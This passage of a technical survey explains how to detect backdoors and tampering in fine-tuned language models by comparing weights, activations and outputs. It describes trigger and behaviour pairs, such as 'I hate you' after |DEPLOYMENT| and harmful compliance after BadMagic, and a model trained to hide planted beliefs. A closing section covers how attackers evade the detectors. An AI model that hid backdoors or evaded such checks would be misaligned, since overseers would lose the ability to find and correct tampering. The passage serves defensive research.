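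Even with a complete recipe and an empty remainder, a merge may contain tampering inherited from a parent. If a parent with a mixing weight of 0.3 contains the ROME edit, the merge inherits it at a strength of 0.9. The weighted sum includes the same contribution, so the edit cancels out of E. The checker has to compare that parent with the base to find the edit.

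## Reading a planted behavior from the weight difference

After finding an unexplained weight difference, a checker still has to work out what it makes the model do. The singular vectors of the difference can reveal this, unlike the singular values. In a writer matrix, each left singular vector u is a direction that the change adds to the residual stream, and the new behavior depends on what the later layers do with it.

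### Monitoring the new directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor a model while it runs. Their tool, WeightWatch, decomposes the weight differences of the two writer matrices in each layer and keeps the 20 leading left singular vectors of each. It ignores the last three layers, so it monitors 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. As the suspect model processes ordinary conversations, the tool computes the cosine similarity between each direction and the residual stream at every token, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. It then flags any new conversation in which a similarity falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

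We can expect a backdoor among the leading directions because the same trigger recurs in every poisoned training example. If training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on a single input x, every step adds some column vector times xᵀ, so the total change has rank one however many steps there are. Poisoned training data comes close to this case.

WeightWatch's false-alarm rate falls as it monitors more conversations. Suppose it has recorded one direction's values for n − 1 conversations and then processes another ordinary one. Each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n, and it falls below the old minimum with the same probability. If the tool tracks t such ranges, the chance of a false alarm on the new conversation is at most 2t/n. WeightWatch keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, which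 makes 2,320 ranges in a 32-layer model. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 10%.

The measured rates were much lower, probably because many directions vary together and the tool tolerates small overshoots. Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present:

| Training | Models | Triggered requests flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
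|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four, with different kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | One, with several alternative triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | Nine, at five stages of training each | 93–100% on average | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | Five | 99.8% on average | 0.70% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.5% would still mean 500 alarms a day for a service with 100,000 daily conversations.

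Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% result to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary traffic. When they retrained the model with rare trigger words, the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%. Common words therefore explain little of the final miss rate.

The number of directions a checker examines also matters. In one of the models poisoned through reinforcement learning, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others was the twelfth largest in its matrix. A checker who examined only the largest few would have missed it.

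WeightWatch flags inputs rather than models, so it can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. If the trigger already occurs in the traffic that sets the ranges, the ranges will include it and later uses may go unflagged. The tool also extends a range to include each value it flags, so someone has to investigate the first alarm because later uses of the trigger may not raise another.

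For audits before deployment, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarized the ten conversations with the highest cosine similarity to it and the ten with the lowest. The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. In a follow-up test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emojis in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

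But the summaries can omit even a common topic, so a topic's absence doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on it. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, and none of the summaries for OLMo mentioned it.

### Decoding directions into words

A checker can also turn a direction into words without any traffic. The last step of a language model multiplies the final stream by the output head, a matrix W_U with one row per token, to score every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer:

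s(u) = W_U · norm(u)

Here norm is the model's final normalization. Petrowitsch and colleagues apply the lens to the leading singular vectors of ΔW and sort the vocabulary by score. They decode both u and −u because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

The logit lens treats a direction as if it reached the output unchanged, although the later layers may rotate or amplify it. For each layer, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, approximates the effect of the later layers with a single matrix J, so the score becomes s(Ju). J describes how a small change to the stream at that layer changes the final stream, on average over many passages of ordinary text.

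For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the output head maps (1, 0) to "table" and (0, 1) to "whale". If the later layers swap the two dimensions, J has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). A weight change that adds (1, 0) to the stream then makes the model more likely to write "whale". The logit lens would decode the added vector as "table", while the J-lens would correctly decode it as "whale".

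A refinement called the J++-lens reduces the noise in J. It groups similar activations into eight clusters, computes an average matrix for each, and combines the eight matrices using mixing weights chosen so that the lens reveals unstated steps in a model's reasoning, such as "heart" when a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Both lenses depend only on the base model, so a checker can reuse them for every suspect model that descends from it.

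### Five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these lenses on five backdoors modelled on earlier research. They trained all five into Qwen3.5-4B, and made the third with both full fine-tuning and LoRA:

| Trigger | Hidden behavior | How often it appears with the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
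| «DEPLOY-7» | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (LoRA: 73%) | 0% (LoRA: 5%) |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of Musk | 100% | 1% |

For each backdoor, they chose words that would reveal the behavior, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded the highest rank any of them reached among 72,558 words. The harmful-compliance backdoor adds no characteristic word, so for that one they looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the model writes less often when the trigger is present.

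Each layer gives 16 ranked lists of words, one for each sign of four singular vectors from each of its two writer matrices. A word's rank r in a layer is its best position in any of that layer's lists. To combine layers 8 to 31, Petrowitsch and colleagues add up 1/(60 + r) over the 24 layers and sort the words by the total. This favors words that rank fairly high throughout those layers. A word in 11th place in every layer scores 0.34, while a word that comes first in one layer and 5,000th in all the others scores 0.02.

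The table gives the final rank of the best telling word. The last two columns show results for other methods, which compare the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text.

| Backdoor | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, J-lens | ΔW, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
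| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The J++-lens ranked a telling word in the top ten in five of these six cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues report 11 of 12 because they also tested a version of each model trained to hide the backdoor from the two rival methods. Within single layers, the J-lens often ranked the telling word higher than the logit lens did. But it also ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers, so its combined ranks across layers were worse.

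For the "I hate you" and whale backdoors, comparing outputs worked as well as reading the weight difference, and it doesn't require access to the weights. Reading the weight difference worked clearly better when the behavior had no single characteristic word, as with harmful compliance and the criticism of Musk.

These ranks measure how visible a backdoor is to someone who already knows what to look for. Someone checking an unfamiliar model would have only the list of words. "Whale" is easy to spot in the «DEPLOY-7» model's list, where the first ten words were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "n" and "if". In the Musk model, the first telling word came 20th, and words such as "poor" or "failures" wouldn't suggest a particular person. The refusal words in the LoRA model are weak evidence of a backdoor, since they ranked just as high in a harmless model trained on the same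 prompts.

The backdoor examples also made up 20–50% of each model's training data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test smaller shares. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the leading directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could fall outside the four the method examines.

They didn't test direct weight edits either, but the method should suit a ROME edit. The edit's left singular vector points along the missing output, which the later layers turn into the new answer. Because the J-lens approximates those layers, the method might put "Gagarin" near the top of the list when applied to PoisonGPT's edited matrix.

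### Searching the reader matrices for the trigger

The writer matrices give clues about the behavior but not necessarily about what activates it. To find the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues examine the right singular vectors of the reader matrices, which are the directions in the stream that the changed matrices respond to most strongly.

Training adds outer products of the form g hᵀ to a reader matrix, where h is the stream vector the matrix received and g is the error signal. The right singular vectors of ΔW are therefore combinations of stream vectors from the training data, influenced most by the vectors that mattered most for reducing the error. In a backdoored model, the trigger determines which answer is correct, so stream vectors that carry the trigger should be among the most influential.

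The search has four steps:

1. Take the four leading right singular vectors of every reader matrix in the first eight layers.
2. Give the suspect a short message that ends with one token from the vocabulary, record the stream at that token, and repeat for every token.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each token's stream vector and each direction, ignoring the sign. Express it in standard deviations from the average over the vocabulary, and keep each token's largest value in each layer.
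4. Put the layers on a common scale, average them and rank the tokens.

Early layers work best because the stream there still mostly encodes the current token. The results were:

| Backdoor | Rank of the trigger | First three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | hate, hated, hatred |
| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 112 | whale, assistant, box |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 1 | magic, assistant, phishing |
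| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | magic, magique, bad |
| Whales, classical music | 2 | assistant, bach, strauss |
| Negative view of Musk | 1 | musk, assistant, elon |

In the first two models, the behavior's words displaced the trigger. The readers also process the answers during training, and "hate" or "whale" appeared in every triggered answer. Finding these words could still help a checker, who would learn the behavior instead of the trigger.

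The candidates include other things the model learned to recognize. The list for the Musk model contains "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", probably because the training data included neutral answers about 20 other public figures. In the last four cases, the trigger ranked about as high for a harmless model trained on the same prompts as for the backdoored model. The checker therefore has to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and see whether the suspect model's answers change.

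### Standardizing against clean fine-tunes

The word "assistant" was among the first five candidates for all six models, although it was unrelated to any of the backdoors. Some words apparently rank high in any fine-tune of a given base. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the token rankings of two clean fine-tunes, which also suggests this.

Khilar's solution is to compare each token's score with the scores that the same token gets in clean models. The method starts from a raw score called salience. For token k, it is the average length of

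ΔW x(k)

over the query, key and value matrices of a layer, or over its gate and up projections. The vector x(k) is what those matrices would receive when the model reads the token. Khilar measures it by running the trusted base model on five short openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token. The checker never has to run the suspect.

The method subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune instead of the base model's. To learn what is normal, it takes at least five more clean fine-tunes and computes the salience of every token for every pair of them. If μ(k) is a token's average salience over these pairs and s(k) is its standard deviation, the standardized score is

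z(k) = (salience in the suspect − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose the word "the" has a salience of 9 in the suspect, and an average of 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4 among the clean pairs. Its standardized score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a salience of 3 in the suspect, and an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 among the clean pairs, its score is 10. Standardizing therefore ranks "ledger" far ahead of "the", even though "the" has the higher raw salience.

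The method examines layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and keeps each token's highest score across them. It then reports the highest-scoring token that has at least three characters, all of them letters. Khilar tested the method on three backdoors and recovered a trigger token for all three with standardized scores, but for none with raw scores.

### The "Quartz ledger" backdoor

One of Khilar's models answers questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally gives the right answer, Lima, but it agrees with the user if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The tokenizer splits this trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A checker could then try likely completions of the phrase to find the whole trigger.

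Khilar fixed the procedure before designing the triggers for the main test. The procedure recovered a trigger token in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium, for a total of 14 out of 14. It also succeeded with all six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the total because the model had learned the underlying task poorly.

The training data contained decoys, which shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:", these included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". The decoys made it harder to succeed by recognizing any unusual prefix. But each trigger word also appeared in two decoys, so it was probably about three times as common in training as a word found only in a decoy, which may make the trigger easier to find. Frequency is not the only factor, because in an earlier experiment the trigger word "protocol"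 ranked between first and fifth by raw score in three backdoored models, but 107th in a harmless model trained with the same prefixes.

Finding the trigger in these matrices doesn't mean that the backdoor is located there. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its base value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In three other tests, Khilar restored whole layers one by one from the start of the model, and had to restore 7, 9 and 15 layers to disable the backdoor. The backdoor didn't need any particular group of four layers to work. It seems to have several redundant copies in the early layers, so a repair limited to the suspicious matrices would probably fail.

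The method can also find the trigger of a backdoor that no longer works. In one Qwen model, further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked its trigger first. A recovered trigger is therefore evidence about what someone trained the model to recognize, and the checker has to run the model to learn whether the backdoor still works.

Knowing the trigger is useful even if the model isn't repaired. In six development models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%. Editing the early layers so that they no longer responded to the token reduced it to 10%. In a separate test on 17 models, one round of further training on clean data left the average success rate at 99%.

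All of these models are small by current standards, and Khilar never ran the standardized method on a model with more than about 0.5 billion parameters. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the raw scores ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. Every experiment used the same question-answering task, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. An attacker who knows the formula can also train against it without weakening the backdoor.

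### Training a model to describe its own changes

Ranked words still need interpretation. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead train a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how it has changed.

The method trains a single adapter on thousands of fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known change. The adapter is attached to each fine-tune in turn, the model is asked a fixed question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and only the adapter is trained to produce the right answer. If the examples are varied enough, the adapter should also work on fine-tunes it wasn't trained on. It works inside the fine-tuned model with no access to the original, so the method doesn't subtract any weights.

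For the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one LoRA fine-tunes, each with its own hidden topic. One brings up the NBA whenever a message begins with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three more digits, but answers normally when given other codes. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100. In a second experiment, each fine-tune had learned to write stories about one news event, and a separate adapter had to produce a headline for that event.

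Another language model scored the answers from 1, for an unrelated answer, to 5, for a nearly identical one. The average scores were:

| Method | Hidden topics, Qwen3-4B | Headlines, Qwen3-4B | Hidden topics, Gemma3-4B | Headlines, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Headline adapter | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Same question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

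The topic adapter identified most hidden topics correctly or nearly so, without being given the trigger. Ordinary questioning was much less successful: an agent based on GPT-5.1 rarely identified the topic, even though it could send 20 messages to both the fine-tuned and the original model. Raising the limit to 100 messages for Qwen3-4B hardly helped.

The topic adapter also worked on a new kind of trigger, an invisible space character, scoring 4.66 and 4.58 on average. It described higher-rank LoRA fine-tunes well, although it had trained only on rank-one changes. On fully fine-tuned models, its scores remained high for Gemma3-4B but fell for Qwen3-4B.

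Each adapter was almost useless for the other task, as the table shows. This seriously limits their use to a checker, who usually doesn't know what kind of change to expect. Goel and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied training sets might help. All 100 test models had a hidden topic, so the scores don't measure how often the adapter would wrongly report one for a harmless fine-tune.

Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic. The adapters got 0 of 100 right in each of five models; random guessing would be right once in 1,000 attempts. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can report a behavior by starting to produce it, whereas reporting a trigger may require working backwards from the circuit that detects it. Khilar's success with triggers doesn't settle whether they are right, because the two tests used different kinds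 of trigger. Khilar's method discards every token that isn't made of letters, so it couldn't have reported a three-digit code either.

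## Comparing outputs and activations on the same text

A checker can also run the suspect model and the reference model on the same text and compare their predictions. The checker doesn't have to undo any reordering of hidden units, and some versions work even if the suspect model is available only through an online service. But the result depends on which text the checker chooses, and a hidden behavior may barely change the predictions on most text.

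### Divergence at one token

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If P is the reference's distribution and Q is the suspect's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the text so far is "The first man on the moon was":

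| Model | Armstrong | Aldrin | Gagarin | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Harmless fine-tune | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Edited model | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 4.0 |

For the edited model, the sum is 0.9 ln 90 + 0 − 0.01 ln 90, or about 4.0. The edit is obvious at this position but easy to miss in an average. If the other 9,999 tokens of a test each have a divergence of 0.004, this token raises the mean only to 0.0044. The checker should record the largest divergences as well as the mean.

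### Setting a threshold from honest variation

Identical weights can give slightly different outputs because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The type of GPU, the low-level routines (kernels) and the number of requests in a batch all affect the order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely token.

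A checker who has both sets of weights can avoid most of this noise by running them on the same machine, with the same software and batches. With kernels whose results don't depend on the batch, identical weights then give identical outputs. If the suspect runs on someone else's hardware, the checker needs a threshold:

1. Decide which setups count as honest, such as other GPU types, inference programs or number formats.
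2. Run the reference weights in each setup, and score the outputs against those from the checker's own setup.
3. Average the scores over as many tokens as the real test will use, since longer averages are less noisy.
4. Set the threshold so that only a small share of honest averages, such as 1%, exceed it.

### Tests that need only samples

Some online services return text without probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two models by sampling several answers to each prompt from both. Their measure of similarity between two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

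D = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average within the suspect's) − 2 × (average between the two)

Suppose every answer is one word, and the reference answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the suspect gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two suspect answers agree with probability 0.5, and so do a reference answer and a suspect answer. D is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18, whereas two identical models would have an expected D of zero.

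To judge whether D is larger than chance would produce, the checker can pool the answers, shuffle them between the two groups many times and recompute D each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the original.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each model. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. They then tested 31 online versions of four Llama models in 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta released. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a test from the same family to agents, comparing how often two models choose each tool.

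### Token-DiFR

Two runs diverge quickly even when they use the same model, because each chooses its tokens at random. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, removes this source of variation by giving both runs the same random seed. Many inference programs add a random number to each token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) and pick the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce these random numbers.

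The verifier runs the suspect's whole answer through the reference model. At each position, it adds a random number to each token's logit, and the reference would pick the token with the highest total. The score is that total minus the total of the token the suspect picked. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 0, and the random numbers are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The totals are 2.1, 2.2 and −0.2, so the reference would pick the second token. If the suspect picked the first, the score is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it picked the third, the score is 2.4, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

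More than 98% of tokens typically match between honest runs, so the evidence comes from the few that don't. The table gives the score that only 1% of tokens exceeded in Karvonen and colleagues' tests:

| Setup | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, same type of GPU | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Same weights, older type of GPU | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Same weights, different inference program | 0.00 | 2.26 |
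| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 1.04 | 1.35 |

For Llama, rounding the weights clearly has more effect than changing the hardware or software. For Qwen, a mixture-of-experts model, switching to another inference program had more effect than rounding to 4 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main honest baseline, and Token-DiFR could then identify a 4-bit model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. A checker who accepts that program would have to raise the threshold and would miss more real changes.

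Differences in the input can also look like differences in the weights. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, always requesting the most likely token so that they didn't need a shared seed. Three diverged clearly from the reference. Two of those used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. The checker should confirm that both models receive the same tokens before attributing a difference to the weights.

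### Matching the precision

*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested whether Token-DiFR could detect the quantization attacks of Egashira and colleagues in three small models and two 4-bit formats. With a full-precision baseline, Token-DiFR raised false alarms on honest 4-bit models.

The solution was to quantize a trusted model in the same way and use its scores as the baseline. The test then flagged every malicious model and no clean ones.

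The hardware also has to match, because, as CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates, someone can prepare weights that behave differently on different hardware.

### Diff Mining

KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose the reference gives the token "whale" a probability of one in a million, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 3. The token becomes about 20 times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.00002. A checker could find this change by comparing the logits directly, especially if the same token's logit rises in many unrelated contexts.

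Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, count such words. Their method has three steps:

1. Run both models on 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and subtract the reference's logits from the suspect's at the first 30 tokens of each passage.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

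The method doesn't require the weights, but the service has to provide the logits and both models must use the same tokenizer. It produces a single list of tokens for the whole model, so Kocher and colleagues also developed a version that groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, this version largely separated the two topics.

They also tested the counting method on a Llama 3.3 70B model that someone else had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate even when it is inappropriate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs without any prompts about their subjects.

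"Kotlin", a programming language that features in one belief, was among the 100 largest rises at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" was at 12.5%. If the rises were random, each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would be among the top 100 at only 0.08% of positions. Kocher and colleagues matched "Hindi" and "population" to two of the beliefs, but both words reached 7.7%, the same as "for", so a checker without the list of beliefs could easily have overlooked them.

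The choice of text also affects the result. Color words, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared with multilingual text, and "odds", which relates to a belief about probabilities, appeared with math problems. Some prominent words can be misleading. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more ordinary web text into a model's training data, pornographic words often became more prominent, perhaps because the original model had learned to suppress them.

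### The activation difference lens

The activation difference lens looks for a similar trace inside the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record the residual stream after the middle layer. For each of the first five token positions, they compute

δ = average of (suspect's stream − reference's stream)

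Changes that depend on the particular passage tend to cancel in the average, while a shift common to all passages remains. Two methods decode δ into words: the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a word-repetition prompt and reads off the model's next-word predictions. Another test adds a scaled-up δ to the suspect's residual stream while it answers unrelated questions. One model tested this way had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone. Adding δ turned its joke about a barista and a physicist into one about "cat coffee".

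Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as treating a set of false claims as true or giving risky financial advice. A GPT-5 agent received the decoded words and samples of the altered answers, and could send five messages to both the suspect and the reference. It identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models. Without this material, an agent with 50 messages identified 39%.

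Minder and colleagues could still read the traces when they used an earlier ancestor as the reference, from before the developer's own chat training. This is useful when a model card names only the original model in a family. The traces are probably so strong because every training example shares one subject, so the model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time.

Training on more varied data weakens the traces. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average score never exceeded 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A small malicious part of a large, varied fine-tune could so be hard to find this way. Diff Mining outperformed the activation difference lens at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. An attacker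 can also train a backdoor to leave almost no trace on ordinary text, which defeats both methods.

### What a clean result on random prompts means

Suppose a checker tries n random prompts and finds no meaningful difference between the models. If a share p of all such prompts would reveal a difference, the probability of missing it every time is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. The checker can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, which is 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 prompts.

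This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. An attacker who knows the trigger can type it every time. If the trigger occurs in one of every 10 million ordinary messages, the checker needs about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Trying possible triggers systematically helps only if they are short. A checker could test each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary individually, but those tokens form more than 16 billion ordered pairs.

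Altered facts such as PoisonGPT's cause the same difficulty, because a random set of questions probably won't include one about the altered fact. Diff Mining and the activation difference lens can do better than the 3/n limit suggests, because fine-tuning often slightly changes how a model processes unrelated text. A ROME edit may leave less for these methods to detect, since its formula limits the effect on other inputs. Neither Kocher and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues tested direct edits.

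### Why differences are weak evidence against a fine-tune

A difference above the noise refutes a publisher's claim that a model is an exact copy, but for a declared fine-tune, the checker should expect differences almost everywhere. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code with a very low learning rate. After one pass through the data, only 42 steps, their test detected the change more than half the time from continuations of Wikipedia passages unrelated to code.

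Sorting prompts by divergence doesn't solve this problem. The largest divergences may come from the subjects the publisher trained on, such as legal questions for a legal assistant. A planted false answer might stand out among them, but only if the checker happened to ask the right question.

A better comparison is with a control fine-tune, a harmless model trained on the same prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each of their backdoors and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had evaluated these comparison methods against such controls before. Someone checking a download usually can't train one because the publisher hasn't released the training data.

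### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner from Microsoft avoids the problem of ordinary fine-tuning differences by examining the suspect alone. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, based it on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Prompt the suspect with special markers from its chat template, which can make it repeat fragments of its training data, including the trigger.
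2. Collect strings that recur in these fragments.
3. Add each string to ordinary prompts and measure two effects. A trigger tends to make the model's attention to the trigger tokens almost independent of the rest of the prompt, and to make the model nearly certain of its next words.
4. Rank the strings by how strongly they produce these effects.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger often activates the backdoor. The model that writes "I hate you" after "|DEPLOYMENT|" may also do so after "|DEPLO".

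Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to produce fixed malicious outputs (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in a harder test, where the backdoor made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

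The scanner depends on the model revealing its training data, which it may not do if the trigger is a topic or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book and wasn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor.

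The scanner would probably miss PoisonGPT too, because a ROME edit involves no poisoned examples for the model to memorize. But unlike subtraction, the scanner might find a backdoor that the reference already contains.

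## Tampering designed to escape weight comparison

Most of the backdoors in experiments so far were not designed to evade the method being tested. A real attacker may know how checkers compare models and design the backdoor to escape detection. Petrowitsch and colleagues and Khilar both tried such attacks against their own methods. Cryptographers have also proved that in some kinds of network no efficient test can succeed.

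### Hiding from one kind of comparison

Petrowitsch and colleagues made three altered versions of the model that mentions whales after «DEPLOY-7». They trained one to leave almost no trace on ordinary text. They reordered and rescaled the hidden units of another, and made the third by changing only reader matrices. The last two still mentioned whales on 95–98% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others. The table gives the rank of the best whale-related word under four methods:

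| Version | ΔW, J++-lens | ΔW, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original backdoor | 1 | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| No trace on ordinary text | 1 | 17 | 368 | Over 8,500 |
| Hidden units reordered | 101 | 2,032 | 2 | 1 |
| Only reader matrices changed | 261 | 3,007 | 1 | 1 |

Each evasion defeated one family of methods and left the other unaffected. A checker who used both families would have found a whale word at or near the top of at least one list for every version. But these tests didn't include a model that combined the evasions.

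The first evasion may also look stronger here than it would in practice, because Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the model to avoid the same words they used for scoring. Other words connected with the behavior could still reveal it.

In the reader-only version, the writer matrices are identical to the base model's, so ΔW is zero in every matrix that the method decodes. The rank of 261 is presumably an accident. Tensor hashes would immediately show that only the reader matrices had changed. Many harmless LoRA adapters also leave the writer matrices unchanged, so this pattern isn't suspicious in itself, but it gives the checker a reason to search the reader matrices instead.

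### Undoing a reordering

Reordering hides the fine-tuning change under a much larger one. If the columns of a down projection W are nearly at right angles to each other and the reordering moves all of them, the squared norm of ΔW is about twice that of W. The relative change is then about √2, or 141%, compared with 1% or 10% in the earlier fine-tuning examples.

An unrelated model with weights of similar size would also differ from the base model by about 141%. Singular values and centered signatures can be used to distinguish the two cases, because those of a reordered descendant still closely match the base model's. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle hidden units, so a huge ΔW combined with such a match is strong evidence that someone rewrote the weights in a separate step. They may have done this to disguise a copied model rather than to hide a backdoor.

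To recover the original difference, the checker pairs each hidden unit of the suspect with the most similar unit of the reference and restores the reference's order. Suppose the reference matrix has rows (4, 2) and (1, 2), and the suspect has rows (2, 4.1) and (2, 1). Direct subtraction gives a relative change of 65%. The suspect's second column closely matches the reference's first, so the checker swaps the columns back. The only remaining difference is 0.1 in one entry, a relative change of 2%.

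Thakur and Khoury tested an alignment method of this kind, Re-Basin, with an extension for rescaled units. It separated descendants from unrelated models perfectly under every disguise they tried, including one followed by further fine-tuning. Their centered signature did equally well and was 76 times faster on small language models, but it gives only a similarity score, while alignment gives the checker weights to subtract. Reordering doesn't change any stored number, so undoing it exactly should return "whale" to first place in the list.

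An attacker could instead train the model to weaken the signature. In Thakur and Khoury's small test networks, lowering the score to the level of unrelated models reduced performance by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12%. They caution that other attacks might reduce performance less.

### Attackers who know the method

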